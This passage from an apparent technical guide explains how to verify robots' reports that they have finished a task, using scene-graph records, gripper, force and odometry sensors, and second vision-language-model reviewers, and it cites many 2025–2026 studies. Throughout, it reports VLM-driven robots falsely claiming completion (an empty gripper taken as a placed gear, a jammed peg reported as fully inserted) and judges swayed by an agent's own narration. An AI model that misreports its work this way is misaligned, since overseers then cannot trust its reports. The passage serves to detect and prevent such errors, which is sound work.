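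The fourth step is the most useful for a robot that reports its progress, because the software can hold back "I have placed the gear" until both conditions pass. The same tests included a VLM that worked from the current image and had no stored record. When the gear slipped, this VLM consistently inferred from the empty gripper that the robot had placed the gear, and went on to the next step.

### What the results measure

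In the first of the two tests behind *VLM-DEWM*'s best-known results, a simulated robot explored a town for 240 steps. The researchers counted how often the stored state of an object out of view matched the simulator. The system scored 93%, a rival that stored observations as conversation logs scored 56%, and a VLM with no separate memory scored 29%.

The second test used a real arm in 60 trials, 20 of which included a deliberate disturbance (a slipping part, an obstacle or a moved target). The arm completed 57 of the 60 trials (95%). The abstract describes this as a recovery rate that rose from below 5% to 95%, but 40 of the trials had no deliberate disturbance to recover from.

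The system identified the cause of 17 of the 20 induced failures, six on the first attempt and 11 on later ones. A 95% confidence interval for that success rate is about 64% to 95%. The three rival systems completed none of their trials. If they faced the same 60 trials, they also failed the 40 without a disturbance, so the comparison measures more than recovery. Neither test measured how often the robot falsely reported completing a task.

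### How independent the record is

In simulation, the researchers gave the system perfect masks and exact object positions to test its memory and planning alone. The 93% therefore measures how well the record keeps track of correct observations, not how often a real camera would add false ones. If a segmentation model merged two red cubes into one, for example, the graph would store a single object, and every later check would compare the report with that mistake.

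The VLM also influences the record in several ways:

- It names the kinds of object to look for, and the software discards everything else from the detailed record. If it doesn't name wine glasses, a broken one will not appear among the unexpected changes.
- It proposes the relations, although the geometric tests can overrule it.
- It helps to decide whether a newly seen object is the one already in the record.
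- It rates each observation's reliability as high, medium, low or bad, and the software gives the new measurement a weight of 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01 accordingly.

The ratings matter most, because they determine how far the evidence can change the record. Suppose that the record places a mug in the sink, but a new measurement places it 10 cm away, on the rim. If the old and new positions are equally uncertain, the updated position is a weighted average, and it moves by

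10 cm × weight / (1 + weight)

| VLM's rating | Weight | How far the recorded position moves |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 5.0 cm |
| Medium | 0.5 | 3.3 cm |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.9 cm |
| Bad | 0.01 | 0.1 cm |

A VLM that wrongly predicts that the mug is in the sink could rate the measurement as bad, and the record would still support its report. The ratings can be useful because depth measurements on glass are unreliable and a VLM can recognise glass. But a fixed rule could lower the measurement's weight when the camera returns few valid pixels, without using the model that wrote the report.

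Once a fact is in the record, the system's instructions tell the VLM not to infer it again from the image and to treat the record as the "Single Source of Truth". This keeps the VLM from contradicting good measurements, but a later report may then only repeat the record, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

The joint angles, the force limits and the comparison of expected with observed states remain largely independent of the VLM. Depth is also independent, but only until the VLM's rating changes its weight. A developer can preserve that independence by keeping the unweighted depth measurements and checking reports against them.

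### Objects that move while the robot isn't looking

A scene graph goes out of date when someone moves an object without the robot seeing it. Rotondi and colleagues note that most systems keep only one estimate of the scene, even when several are plausible. A mug that was in the sink an hour ago may now be in the dishwasher or on the draining board, but the graph has only one position for it.

Some scene graphs aren't updated even after the robot itself moves objects. *VLM-DEWM* tested a rival system that built its graph at the start and never updated the relations. That system completed none of 50 simulated assembly tasks because it kept planning with the positions objects had before the robot moved them.

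A graph that tracks the robot's actions can avoid this problem without storing much detail. *MoMaStage* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks only which area the robot is in and what each gripper is holding. In simulated household tasks, 96% to 100% of the resulting plans matched the correct sequence, compared with 16% to 35% for an adapted version of SayPlan. But the graph doesn't record where objects are resting, so it can test "my gripper is empty" but not "the mug is in the sink".

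Each time the robot scans an area and doesn't see an object that should be there, *VLM-DEWM* multiplies its confidence in that object by 0.95. It marks the object as uncertain when confidence falls below 0.6. Starting from a confidence of 1, that takes ten scans, so a robot could look into an empty sink nine times and still have an active record of a mug there. The slow decline protects the record when something briefly blocks the view, but it gives too little weight to a clear view. Suppose there is a 90% chance the mug is in the sink, and the detector finds 95% of mugs that are present and wrongly reports a mug 10% of the time when there is none. One clear view with no mug detected should lower the chance to 33%, but multiplying by 0.95 lowers it only to 86%.

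If the robot doesn't scan the area, this confidence never falls. Instead, the software adds a variance of 10 cm² per axis to the object's position in every cycle in which the robot doesn't see it. After nine cycles, an object with an initial uncertainty of 1 cm has an uncertainty of 9.5 cm. The proximity test would then accept that this object is touching another whose position is known to 1 cm, even with a recorded gap of 26 cm. The test would thus accept more claims when it uses old records than when it uses new ones. The robot looks again at any object it is about to handle, but a report can mention objects it won't touch.

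Depth can help distinguish an object that has gone from one that is hidden. The software calculates the depth at which the recorded mug should appear and compares it with the new measurement. If the measured surface is nearer, something is blocking the view and the record remains untested. If it is farther away, the camera is apparently seeing through the mug's recorded position, so the mug has probably moved. If the depths match, something is still there, although it may be another object.

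When the robot can't take another look, it can still report accurately by saying when it last saw the object. If it says "I last saw the mug in the sink at 2:05" instead of "the mug is in the sink," the report remains true after someone moves the mug.

### Glass and shiny metal

A wrong depth reading can be more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose the gripper is holding a drinking glass 20 cm above the sink and the camera points down. The colour image gives a good mask of the glass, but the depth camera measures the bottom of the sink through the glass. The software combines the two and places the glass on the bottom of the sink. The claim "the glass is in the sink" then passes the geometric test even though the glass is still in the air.

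Taking the median depth doesn't reliably prevent this error. If 40% of the pixels in the mask show the background, the median usually still lies on the glass, but it moves to the background once more than half do. A slight change in the light could therefore make the measured position jump by 20 cm. The spread of the depth values doesn't always reveal the error either, because the bottom of the sink is flat and gives consistent readings.

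Missing depth is easier to notice, but the software should still treat a claim as untested when the test gives no result. In *VLM-DEWM*, the software compares flat masks instead when depth is unreliable, and glare or transparent objects can leave the geometric test with no result. In a separate set of 20 trials with the full system on the real arm, the only complete failure came when glare on a laser distance sensor put the target's measured position outside the robot's reach and triggered a safety stop.

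Moving the camera can expose a false depth reading. If the camera measures the surface behind the glass, the glass appears to be on the bottom of the sink when viewed from above and against the wall when viewed from the side. A solid mug's calculated position stays the same from both views. The software can also locate the glass without depth by finding where the lines of sight from the two colour images cross. This still requires good masks, but it doesn't rely on light bouncing back from the glass.

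## Check grasps, contact and movement with the robot's body sensors

A depth camera can mistakenly locate a drinking glass at the bottom of the sink while the gripper is still holding it 20 cm above. The robot's body sensors would reveal this error, because the fingers have stopped at the width of the glass and the wrist is carrying its weight. Body sensors can test three common claims: "I am holding the mug", "I released it" and "I moved to the sink".

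### What each sensor measures

**Finger gap.** An encoder on the gripper motor counts its turns, and software converts the count into the distance between the fingers.

**Motor current** rises with the torque the motor produces, so it jumps when the fingers meet resistance. *Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* (2026) describes a contact test that first averages the current while the fingers close freely, then registers contact only when the current rises above that baseline and stays there. The test registered no false contacts in 1,500 simulated closings on nothing. However, the fingers squeeze the object slightly before the test responds.

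The meaning of a current reading depends on the gripper. The prosthetic hand in *Stable In-hand Manipulation for a Lightweight Four-motor Prosthetic Hand* (2026) keeps its grip mechanically, so its current spikes at first contact and then falls, and a low current later doesn't show that the hand is empty. *Nori A3* (2026) describes a gripper with soft fingers, where current rises smoothly as the grip tightens. Rigid fingers produce a sudden step, which is hard to tell from the effects of the gripper's own motion. Current also can't show where the contact is. *Hybrid Roller-Jamming Gripper for Object Acquisition and Retention Under Pose Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a current reading can't confirm that both sides of the gripper touch the object or that the grasp is stable.

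**Wrist force.** A sensor between the arm and the hand measures the weight of the hand and anything it carries. Subtracting the weight of the empty hand gives the weight of the object. The arm has to be still, because accelerating a 1 kg hand upward at 2 m/s² adds 2 N to the reading, more than half the weight of a 350 g mug.

Software calculates where the robot's hand is from the arm's joint angles and the lengths of its links. For a wheeled base, it calculates position by counting wheel turns.

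### Four cases that look alike to some sensors

Suppose the mug weighs 350 g and has a handle 8 mm thick, and the fingers open to 80 mm. With the arm still, the readings might look like this:

| Case | Finger gap | Motor current | Weight at the wrist | What a camera adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug held by its handle | 8 mm | High | 3.4 N | Whether it is the right mug |
| Gripper closed on nothing | 0 mm | High | 0 N | Where the mug is |
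| Wooden spoon with an 8 mm handle | 8 mm | High | 0.4 N | That the object is a spoon |
| Mug stuck to an open finger by its handle | 80 mm | Low | 3.4 N | That the mug is hanging there |

No single sensor separates all four cases. The current is high in the first three, including the empty gripper, because closed fingers press against each other when nothing is between them. The finger gap identifies the empty gripper but can't distinguish the mug from the spoon. A robot without a wrist force sensor would mistake the last case for a clean release.

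Together, the three readings distinguish the four cases. But if the robot picked up a different mug of the same model, every reading would match the first row. To tell the two mugs apart, the robot would need a camera or a record of which mug was between its fingers when they closed.

### "I released it"

After a release, the gap should be wider than the handle, the current should be low and the extra weight should be gone. These readings are the same whether the robot set the mug down or dropped it.

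The order of events can distinguish setting a mug down from dropping it. The sink takes the mug's weight before the fingers open when the robot sets it down, but in a drop the wrist is still carrying the full weight when the fingers open or the handle slips out. The joint angles at that moment show how high the hand was. This test needs a timestamped log of the readings.

Even a good log covers only what happens at the hand, so it wouldn't show a mug rolling over after release. This may partly explain why the automatic checks in *RUIBench* were less accurate for placements than for grasps. *VLM-DEWM* uses a new observation as well as force readings, and rolls back its record unless the observation shows the expected change in position.

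### "I moved to the sink"

If the arm is bolted to the counter, the software can check this claim almost directly by calculating the hand's position from the joint angles and comparing it with the known position of the sink. A robot on wheels also has to estimate its own position, because its wheels can turn without moving it the expected distance.

Its state estimator can test that estimate. It predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual one, and scales the difference by its expected uncertainty:

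d² = (actual − predicted)² / (σ_p² + σ_m²)

Here σ_p and σ_m are the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. If both uncertainties are correct and the errors are independent and normally distributed, d² stays below 3.84 in 95% of measurements. For several measurements at once, the formula takes the same matrix form as *VLM-DEWM*'s proximity test, and the threshold is higher.

Suppose the robot starts 3.00 m from the wall behind the sink. Its wheel rotations indicate that it has driven 2.00 m towards the wall, so its laser distance sensor should read 1.00 m. The prediction has an uncertainty of 4 cm and the laser 3 cm, so the denominator is 16 + 9 = 25 cm².

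- If the laser reads 1.04 m, d² is 16 / 25 = 0.64, and the measurement agrees with the claimed movement.
- If the laser reads 1.30 m, d² is 900 / 25 = 36. The robot has probably stopped short, perhaps because its wheels slipped on a wet floor.

The threshold has to suit the measurement rate. At ten measurements a second, a 95% threshold would cause a false alarm about every two seconds. A threshold of 10.83, which a correct estimate exceeds once in 1,000 measurements, would cause one about every 100 seconds. The uncertainties also have to be realistic because, as in the proximity test, overestimating them lets large errors pass.

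### Consistent but wrong

The test can detect wheel slip only if some measurement doesn't come from the wheels. Without the laser, the estimator might predict how far the wheels turn from the motor commands and compare that with the encoder readings. Wheels slipping on a wet floor can still turn as commanded, so d² stays near zero. The robot then reports that it has reached the sink when it is 30 cm short.

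Slow drift can make the estimate wrong even with the laser. Suppose the robot stands still, but a fault shifts the laser reading by 1 mm with each measurement. With the uncertainties above, the estimate moves 16/25, or 64%, of the way towards each new measurement. It follows the faulty readings so closely that, apart from ordinary noise, the difference settles at about 1.6 mm and d² at about 0.001. After 300 measurements, or 30 seconds, the estimate is wrong by about 30 cm, the same error that failed the test when it appeared all at once.

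Averaging the differences wouldn't reliably reveal this drift either. With 5 cm of expected variation in each difference, the average of 300 still has an uncertainty of about 3 mm, nearly twice the 1.6 mm offset. The robot needs an occasional measurement that doesn't share the fault. It could look for a marker fixed to the sink, or touch the sink's edge and compare the point of contact with the expected one.

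### ProTracer: using body signals to find the moment of failure

Body sensors also show when something happened, which can be hard to see in a video. In *ProTracer*, Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe a gripper that opens too early at 13.7 seconds, causing a spill that isn't visible until 16.4 seconds. Their system examines a recording after the attempt to find when the failure began, defined as the earliest point at which the robot leaves a valid course and never recovers, so a missed grasp followed by a successful retry doesn't count.

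The system works in four steps.

1. **Simplify the signals.** At each moment, the software records whether each gripper is opening, closing or still, and whether each hand is moving. It ignores speed and distance at this stage.
2. **Find the action boundaries.** The software divides the recording into segments in which these values stay nearly constant. A segment's cost is the number of values that differ from the most common one for that signal. If a gripper is still for four samples, closes for three and is still for five, treating all 12 as one segment costs 3. Adding boundaries before and after the closing reduces the cost to 0. If there are too many segments, the software removes the boundaries that matter least.
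3. **Describe each segment.** Fixed rules turn the readings into text about the gripper, the hand's direction and distance, and the wrist's rotation. Because no language model writes this text, it can't contain invented movements, although it will repeat any sensor error.
4. **Diagnose the attempt.** A VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first describes images selected using the boundaries. It then receives those descriptions together with the text about the robot's movements, and decides whether the attempt failed, when and how.

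On 50 recordings with action boundaries marked by people, this method found 70% of the boundaries to within half a second, while selecting moments by visual motion found 41%.

Dong and colleagues also built a benchmark, FailTime, with 123 tasks. Its short part has 1,539 recordings averaging 12 seconds. Its long part has 100 recordings averaging 54 seconds, made on two kinds of two-armed robot. Six people spent more than 120 hours labelling when and how the failures began, and their times differed by an average of 0.05 seconds. The table shows the results on the short test recordings when the researchers removed one kind of evidence.

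| Evidence given to the VLM | Start of failure found within 0.5 s | Type of failure correct | Success or failure correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and body signals | 71.2% | 72.9% | 99.3% |
| Images only | 30.8% | 57.4% | 98.2% |
| Body signals only | 23.7% | 15.0% | 90.3% |

Body signals greatly improved the timing, but they added only about one percentage point in the last column, which matters most for false completion claims. The published percentages imply that the test set had 406 failures and 49 successes, so a system that always answered "failed" would score 89.2%, only about one point below the 90.3% for body signals alone.

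The long recordings left more room for improvement. Gemini correctly judged success or failure in 67% of them from video frames alone, 68% with the raw body readings added, and 87% with the full ProTracer method. The raw readings hardly helped, so most of the gain came from how the system selected images and described movements. But Google's Robotics-ER 1.6 scored 88% from video alone, so body signals aren't the only way to reach that accuracy.

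A diagnosis takes 40 to 60 seconds and costs about $0.09. That may be acceptable for reviewing failures afterwards, but it is far too slow for deciding whether to open the gripper.

### A reading given to the VLM is no longer a separate check

ProTracer's VLM uses the body readings as evidence when it writes its diagnosis, so they can't independently confirm that diagnosis. The same is true of a detector's output once it is in the prompt.

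*TacZero* (Tanaka, 2026) shows that a model can also misinterpret a reading it has received. GPT-6 Astra used camera images and the robot's state, including motor currents, to control a real arm that had to push a peg to the bottom of a hole. In some trials, it also received readings from a touch sensor on one finger. It succeeded in 15 of 20 trials when given the touch readings as numbers, and in 10 of 20 without them. If touch had no effect, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in five.

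In some failed trials with touch readings, the model reported that the peg had reached the bottom when it had jammed partway down. In its final note for a successful trial, the model cited an increased vertical touch response as the sign of bottom contact. A jammed peg can produce the same response, so the reading was compatible with both success and failure.

A separate test could compare the hand's final height with its expected height when the peg is fully inserted. This would catch a peg that jammed high in the hole, but a peg that slipped upward between the fingers could still pass.

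Developers can give the VLM some readings and still keep a useful check on its report. For example, they could give it the finger gap and reserve the wrist force for testing the report. If they give it both, a conflict between the report and either reading is still a strong warning, because the model may have ignored or misread its evidence.

### Using body signals to decide when to look

You can also keep the two sources separate by using body signals to decide when to run a camera check, without showing those signals to the model that examines the image. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for simulated household tasks. A motion planner drives the robot between places, and a VLA handles objects. Before the robot moves on, a VLM has to confirm that the VLA has finished.

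The software requests this check when the body readings suggest that a movement such as a pick or a place has just ended. For a pick, the fingers must close and stop with a gap between them. For a place, they must release the object. The VLM then receives an image and a completion criterion, and outputs yes or no.

The criterion describes a state, such as "there is one soda can in the trash can", instead of an action, such as "the robot placed the soda can in the trash can". The state is easier to check because a single image can show it, but the image can't show who caused it. A can that was already there would therefore also satisfy the criterion. Checking the state before the robot acts, or asking for the expected number of cans, would prevent that mistake.

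In one example, a scheduled check ran before the gripper had closed on a trash can. The head camera image showed the trash can, and the VLM wrongly marked the step as complete. The body-signal trigger waited until the fingers had closed and stopped, then sent the image from that gripper's wrist camera, and the VLM classified the step correctly.

Fewer checks also mean fewer chances for a false "yes". If each check wrongly accepted an unfinished step 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, 12 checks would produce at least one false "yes" 46% of the time. In practice, the errors may be correlated because the images are similar.

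To measure the trigger's effect, Choe and colleagues replaced it with a check every ten seconds on 12 tasks. The average share of goal conditions the robot satisfied fell from 0.29 to 0.16, close to the 0.14 for a VLA without the planner or the checks. These figures measure task progress in simulation, not the number of false reports. If the trigger never registers the end of a movement, no check runs and the robot continues until it runs out of time, even if it has already finished.

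### Policies that follow the body and ignore the scene

Body readings can also cause errors when a robot relies on them too heavily. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real arm controlled by the VLA π₀. The researchers made the gripper close too early, so the body signals suggested a grasp but the camera showed the cup outside the gripper. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm continued to the destination without the cup. With the body signals hidden from the VLA, this happened in 17 of 50 trials, but success in normal use fell from 70% to 40%.

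The VLA needed the signals for ordinary movement, so the problem was how it used them. A separate test could have required the finger gap to match the cup's width and a camera to show the cup moving with the hand. Li and colleagues call this kind of error "false completion", but they infer completion from the robot's movements. The VLA doesn't report in words, so the 46 trials aren't directly comparable with the false-claim rates of coding agents.

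Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that policies using both vision and body state performed 15.8% worse than policies using vision alone. To find out when the problem arose, they ran a vision-only policy on an assembly task and replaced it with the combined policy for ten time steps at a time. The switch did little harm during steady movement but clearly hurt performance when the robot had to locate the base or fit the parts together. They trace this to training. Body signals are simple and predict most of the next movement, so the model learns to use them quickly and learns less from the images.

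*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites both of these warnings but reports a modest benefit from body signals in its own simulated kitchen tests. Without body state, the VLA completed 54.6% of attempts at 45 short tasks. Adding the current state in five ways gave success rates of 55.7% to 57.7%, and only the largest gain was statistically clear.

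Recent history mattered more on 20 longer tasks. The success rate was 39.0% when Zhao and colleagues fed eight successive readings into the part of the VLA that generates movements, and 30.8% when they filled the same eight places with copies of the current reading. Much longer histories made control worse, especially for knobs and switches. The study didn't include force readings or real robots, and all its models started from the same pretrained VLA, so it doesn't rule out the failures that the other two studies found.

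When a robot reports its own progress, the danger is that the report and the movement may depend on the same internal signal. For example, the arm completes its usual path to the sink, the gripper opens, and the robot reports that the mug is in the sink. Checking only the path and the gripper would not catch the error if the mug never left the counter.

### VLMs that don't register their own bodies

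Without body signals, a VLM has to work out from images what its body is doing. *HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLMs in control of a simulated human-like body. Each model had to find an object, walk to it and, in about half of the 1,218 episodes, sit on it. Separate software produced the movements and prevented falls, so most failures came from the VLM's decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1, completed 16.8% of the episodes that required sitting.

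The models usually recognised the target once it was in view, but often misjudged where their own body was. Together, the nine models found and acknowledged the target in 5,473 episodes, but failed to reach it and stop in 3,706 of them. In 30% of those failures, the model stopped and reported that it had arrived while still more than 20 cm away. In another 20%, it arrived but kept walking. In 14%, the model kept commanding forward steps while its body was jammed against an obstacle.

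The models also missed contacts. Depending on the model, the body collided with something in 35% to 51% of steps, not counting the feet touching the floor. In one episode, an arm knocked over a chair that had been clearly visible a few frames earlier, and the model never registered the contact. Of the 513 episodes in which a model reached a seat but failed to sit on it, 58% ended with the body sitting down where there was nothing beneath it.

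The results show why a robot shouldn't rely on a VLM to report its own collisions from images alone. The models received only camera images and a text history, so the results don't show that VLMs ignore body readings or contact signals when they have them. Simple software could catch many of the models' errors, for example by comparing the commanded steps with the distance moved, or by requiring pressure at the hips before accepting "I am sitting down".

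Anthropic's tests of language models on robots found similar problems with movement. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, had models steer a simulated four-legged robot by giving speed commands to software that controlled its legs. Two of the 11 tasks tested whether a model noticed that the robot hadn't moved as commanded:

- In drift detection, the robot had to patrol four points while the test gradually corrupted its movement commands.
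- In turn correction, the model ordered a turn, had to see from the next image that the turn was incomplete, and then had to correct it.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on turn correction, so models can improve at noticing such errors. But the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored only 54 out of 100 across all 11 tasks. Adding the robot's heading in degrees as text improved the overall score in every configuration tested, while most visual aids helped little.

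The robot's heading is also well suited to a check outside the model. If the robot commands a 90° turn but its heading changes by only 70°, and the combined uncertainty is 5°, then d² = 20² / 5² = 16, so the software should reject the report "I turned into the corridor". A real robot's heading sensor can drift, so the software should also occasionally compare the heading with a fixed landmark.

No model completed a loop of the office corridors on a real four-legged robot. Sometimes a model wrongly concluded that it had turned into a corridor and walked well along it. In another run, Opus 4.6 judged that a small trash can was out of the robot's way. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg on it and dragged the can for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the run. A check on the leg's motor current might have detected the extra load.

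## Have a second vision-language model review the evidence

Some claims have no simple sensor test. If a laundry robot reports "the shirt is folded neatly", a depth camera can measure the shirt's outline and height, but a developer would still have to write a rule that separates a neat fold from a sloppy one, and another for trousers. "The counter is clean" poses the same problem. A VLM can judge a picture by a criterion written in ordinary words, so some designers have a second VLM call review the evidence before the system accepts a report. This reviewer can make the same mistakes as the model it reviews, so its value depends on how much the two have in common and on how often the reviewer is wrong.

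### Four degrees of separation

| Reviewer | What the separation removes | What can still mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Nothing | The plan, the earlier statement that the task is done, the model's habits and the images |
| Same model, fresh conversation | The plan and the earlier statement | The model's habits, including its language prior, and the images |
| Different model, same images | Habits particular to one model | Habits common to many models, blocked views and glare |
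| Different model, other views or sensor records | Faults in the original images | Habits common to many models and a badly written criterion |

How independent a reviewer needs to be depends on what caused the error. If the robot declared success because its plan had reached the last step, but the picture clearly shows the mug on the rim of the sink, the same model may notice the mistake in a fresh conversation. In *RUIBench*, a judge with no memory of the attempt recognised 81% of the false completion claims from an agent that ran the same model. If the model mistakes a steel bowl for the sink, it will probably do so again in a fresh conversation, but a different model may not. If steam hides the rim, only another camera or a sensor record can help.

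Starting a fresh conversation keeps the robot's account from the second model only if the developer also leaves it out of the new prompt. Zhao and Yang found that a claim of progress in one log line could overturn a judge's correct verdict. *OSReward* (2026), which tests models that judge computer-use agents, describes a similar case. The judge gave more weight to an agent's narration of its own work than to the terminal record, which didn't contain the command the task required.

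### Comparing a description with its repeats

Some checks don't show the reviewer any image. *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can catch errors in their own descriptions of traffic. The models, which included GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA, described each of 500 photographs three times. People marked the sentences as correct or incorrect. The model that wrote a sentence then checked whether its other captions of the same photograph supported it. This tests only consistency, so it can miss an error that the model repeats across captions.

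GPT-4o passed 59% of its incorrect sentences and rejected 9% of its correct ones. LLaVA passed 75% and rejected 11%. LLaVA often reported parking meters and fire hydrants that weren't there. Comparing captions can't expose an error that the model makes in every caption.

More than 99% of GPT-4o's sentences were correct, so the published rates imply that about 98% of the rejected sentences were true. The 59% is imprecise because it could come from as few as 22 incorrect sentences, 13 of which passed. Checking sentence by sentence also can't reveal what the description leaves out. GPT-4o's captions had a recall of only 78% when measured against the dataset's labels for traffic participants such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

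### MotorMind: the verifier receives the robot's claim

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a general-purpose VLM control an arm with commands such as "move forward by 12 mm". The same model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, plans the task, proposes the movements and verifies the results in separate calls with different instructions. The plan divides the task into subgoals, each with a success criterion. For a subgoal such as "the mug is in the sink", verification works as follows.

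1. **Request.** The call that proposes movements signals that the subgoal is complete. The software treats this only as a request for an assessment.
2. **Measure.** If the robot's own measurements already settle the matter, for example by showing that the gripper lost the mug, the software doesn't need a verdict from the VLM.
3. **Compare.** Otherwise, the verifier receives images of the scene before the step and now, evidence about the robot's state, and the robot's claim. Its instructions add that it is "not obliged to agree" with the robot.
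4. **Continue or recover.** If the verifier accepts the subgoal, the robot goes on to the next one. If not, it tries again or makes a new plan. A further check covers the whole task at the end.

In Choe and colleagues' system, a can that was already in the trash could satisfy the criterion. The earlier image addresses this problem because the verifier can compare it with the later one to check whether anything changed.

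It is riskier to show the verifier the robot's claim, because a log line can easily sway a judge. The instruction not to defer may reduce this effect, but Li and colleagues didn't compare verifiers with and without the claim. The verifier also reads a memory note that the same model wrote, so the model's earlier interpretation can still influence it.

Without its verifier, the system's success rate on simulated tasks fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. If each of the 30 tasks ran once, that is a difference of two tasks, and even with 60 runs it would be only four runs. In another test, changing only the time limit moved the success rate between 50.0% and 66.7%, with the lower rates at the longer limits. A drop of 6.7 percentage points could therefore easily be due to chance. Removing the ability to make a new plan lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points, so the robot's ability to recover mattered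 much more in these tests than the verifier did.

This comparison measures task success, not the number of false reports. Even with the verifier, premature claims of completion remained a major cause of failure. The researchers also asked several models 80 yes-or-no questions about whether a subgoal was complete. GPT-6 Astra answered 82.5% correctly, taking 8.7 seconds per question, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answered 65% correctly, taking 0.3 seconds. The questions showed only the current scene, so the actual verifier, which also receives the earlier image and the robot's measurements, may do better than 65%.

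### Know Your Body: the reviewer doesn't receive the planner's account

Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Body*, keep the planner's strategy and its story of success away from the reviewer. Their robot calls the reviewer when the planner asks to finish, and also after grasps and releases, at proposed milestones and when progress stalls. The reviewer receives:

- the question to decide and success criteria that it can't change
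- current images and relevant earlier ones
- records of the movements the robot actually made, as opposed to those it requested
- any intervention by a person
- earlier evidence against success that nobody has resolved.

It must cite the evidence for its verdict, including the current observation, and list any requirement that the robot hasn't met. There are three possible answers:

| Answer | When the reviewer should give it | Example |
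|---|---|---|
| Pass | Current evidence positively supports every requirement in question | An image shows the released mug at the bottom of the sink |
| Needs work | A requirement isn't met, or the view is unclear | The arm hides the sink, so the robot should move it and take another picture |
| Blocked | The reviewer has no means of judging | The criterion is that the mug is sterile |

The "needs work" and "blocked" answers prevent a pass when evidence is missing. The instructions also warn against some misleading inferences from body sensors. A gripper reading alone doesn't prove that the robot is holding or has released an object, and a completed movement doesn't prove contact. A pass covers only the question asked, so confirming a grasp doesn't confirm that the task succeeded.

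Citations make a verdict easier to audit, but they don't show that the model read the images correctly. The same is true of the photographs from Wang and colleagues' inspection robot. Lou and colleagues call their design "reasoning-blind rather than sensor-independent", because the planner and the reviewer may use the same cameras and even the same VLM. They therefore don't let a passing verdict from the reviewer update the robot's lasting knowledge of its body. Those updates require separate measurements.

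The full system completed 12 of 16 trials on a real arm, compared with 4 of 16 for the same VLM in ordinary agent software. But the full system also included a model of the robot's body, which helped the VLM choose movements, and the researchers didn't test the system without the reviewer, so the trials don't show how much the reviewer contributed or how many false reports it stopped. A more direct test would give two reviewers the same recorded attempts, only one of them with the planner's account, and count each reviewer's mistakes.

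### False passes and false rejections

A reviewer can pass a failed attempt or reject a successful one. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) measured both errors when VLMs judged videos of simulated robot arms. Half of the 1,032 videos showed successes and half failures. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every video ten times. The error rates below are calculated from the published average precision and recall.

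| Task | Failures passed by GPT-4.1 | Successes rejected by GPT-4.1 | Failures passed by Gemini | Successes rejected by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Put an object in a container | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |
| Put one object on another | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |

A robot with GPT-4.1 as its reviewer would make few false completion claims, but it would have to repeat three-quarters of its successful attempts to move one object near another. Gemini would approve more than half of the robot's failures on the same task. Four open models did worse, approving every video in a small preliminary test.

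Attempts wrongly passed as successes typically included ones where the arm almost placed the object, made the right kind of movement without finishing, or put a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can. A robot's own VLM is likely to make the same mistakes.

The models' confidence was little help in finding the errors. GPT-4.1 gave its chosen verdict an average probability of 98% to 99%, depending on the task, and Gemini gave its verdict more than 99.9%. Saurabh and colleagues found that uncertainty was only weakly linked to error, so sending only low-confidence verdicts to a person for review would miss most of the errors.

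The models also rated how well the robot had performed a task, as high, medium or low quality, which is closer to judging whether a shirt is folded neatly. GPT-4.1 did best when rating how the arm put one object on another, but it was right only 48% of the time. On moving one object near another, both models were right about 20% of the time. They often missed an unsteady grip or a slight collision in the middle of a video that ended well. Reviewers may therefore be least reliable on claims about quality, which most need a reviewer because no sensor can test them.

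These two models are old, and current ones should do better, but reviewers are still far from reliable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites FailBench, a test of 13 VLM-based failure detectors. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognises, so a detector that passed everything would score 0.5.

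### What Gemini Robotics ER 2's scores measure

Google says that Gemini Robotics ER 2, which it released in July 2026, is good at tracking progress and recognising when a task is complete. Hansen and Xu give two scores that readers could easily mistake for the model's accuracy at checking completion.

The model scored 57.4% on progress classification, which assigns each video frame to one of five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Guessing evenly among the levels would score about 20%. Confusing 30% progress with 50% counts as an error, but it wouldn't cause a false completion claim. However, a mug held just above the sink and a mug resting in it could both belong to the top level, so even a correct classification might not show whether the task was done.

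The model scored 91.3% on moment-finding, where it looks for the frame in which an important event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. On average, it was off by 0.96 seconds. The score measures how well the model finds when an event happened, but a completion check also has to recognise when the event never happened.

Hansen and Xu treat success detection as a separate ability and report that ER 2 was more accurate at it than the other models they compared. To choose a reviewer, a developer needs separate rates for false passes and false rejections, because even an exact accuracy figure would depend on the mix of successes and failures in the test.

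Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists success detection among the model's strengths but tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work. The model shouldn't be the only check on a claim such as "it is safe to reach across".

### Guardian: training a reviewer on failures

General-purpose VLMs are trained on few examples of robot failures, and most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) automatically turned such demonstrations into failures. In simulation, they changed one step so that the gripper didn't close, missed the object, picked up the wrong object or put the correct one in the wrong place. They couldn't change the movements in recordings of real robots, so they changed the instruction to no longer match the images, or replaced the final image with the first one to show no progress. They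 also generated faulty plans.

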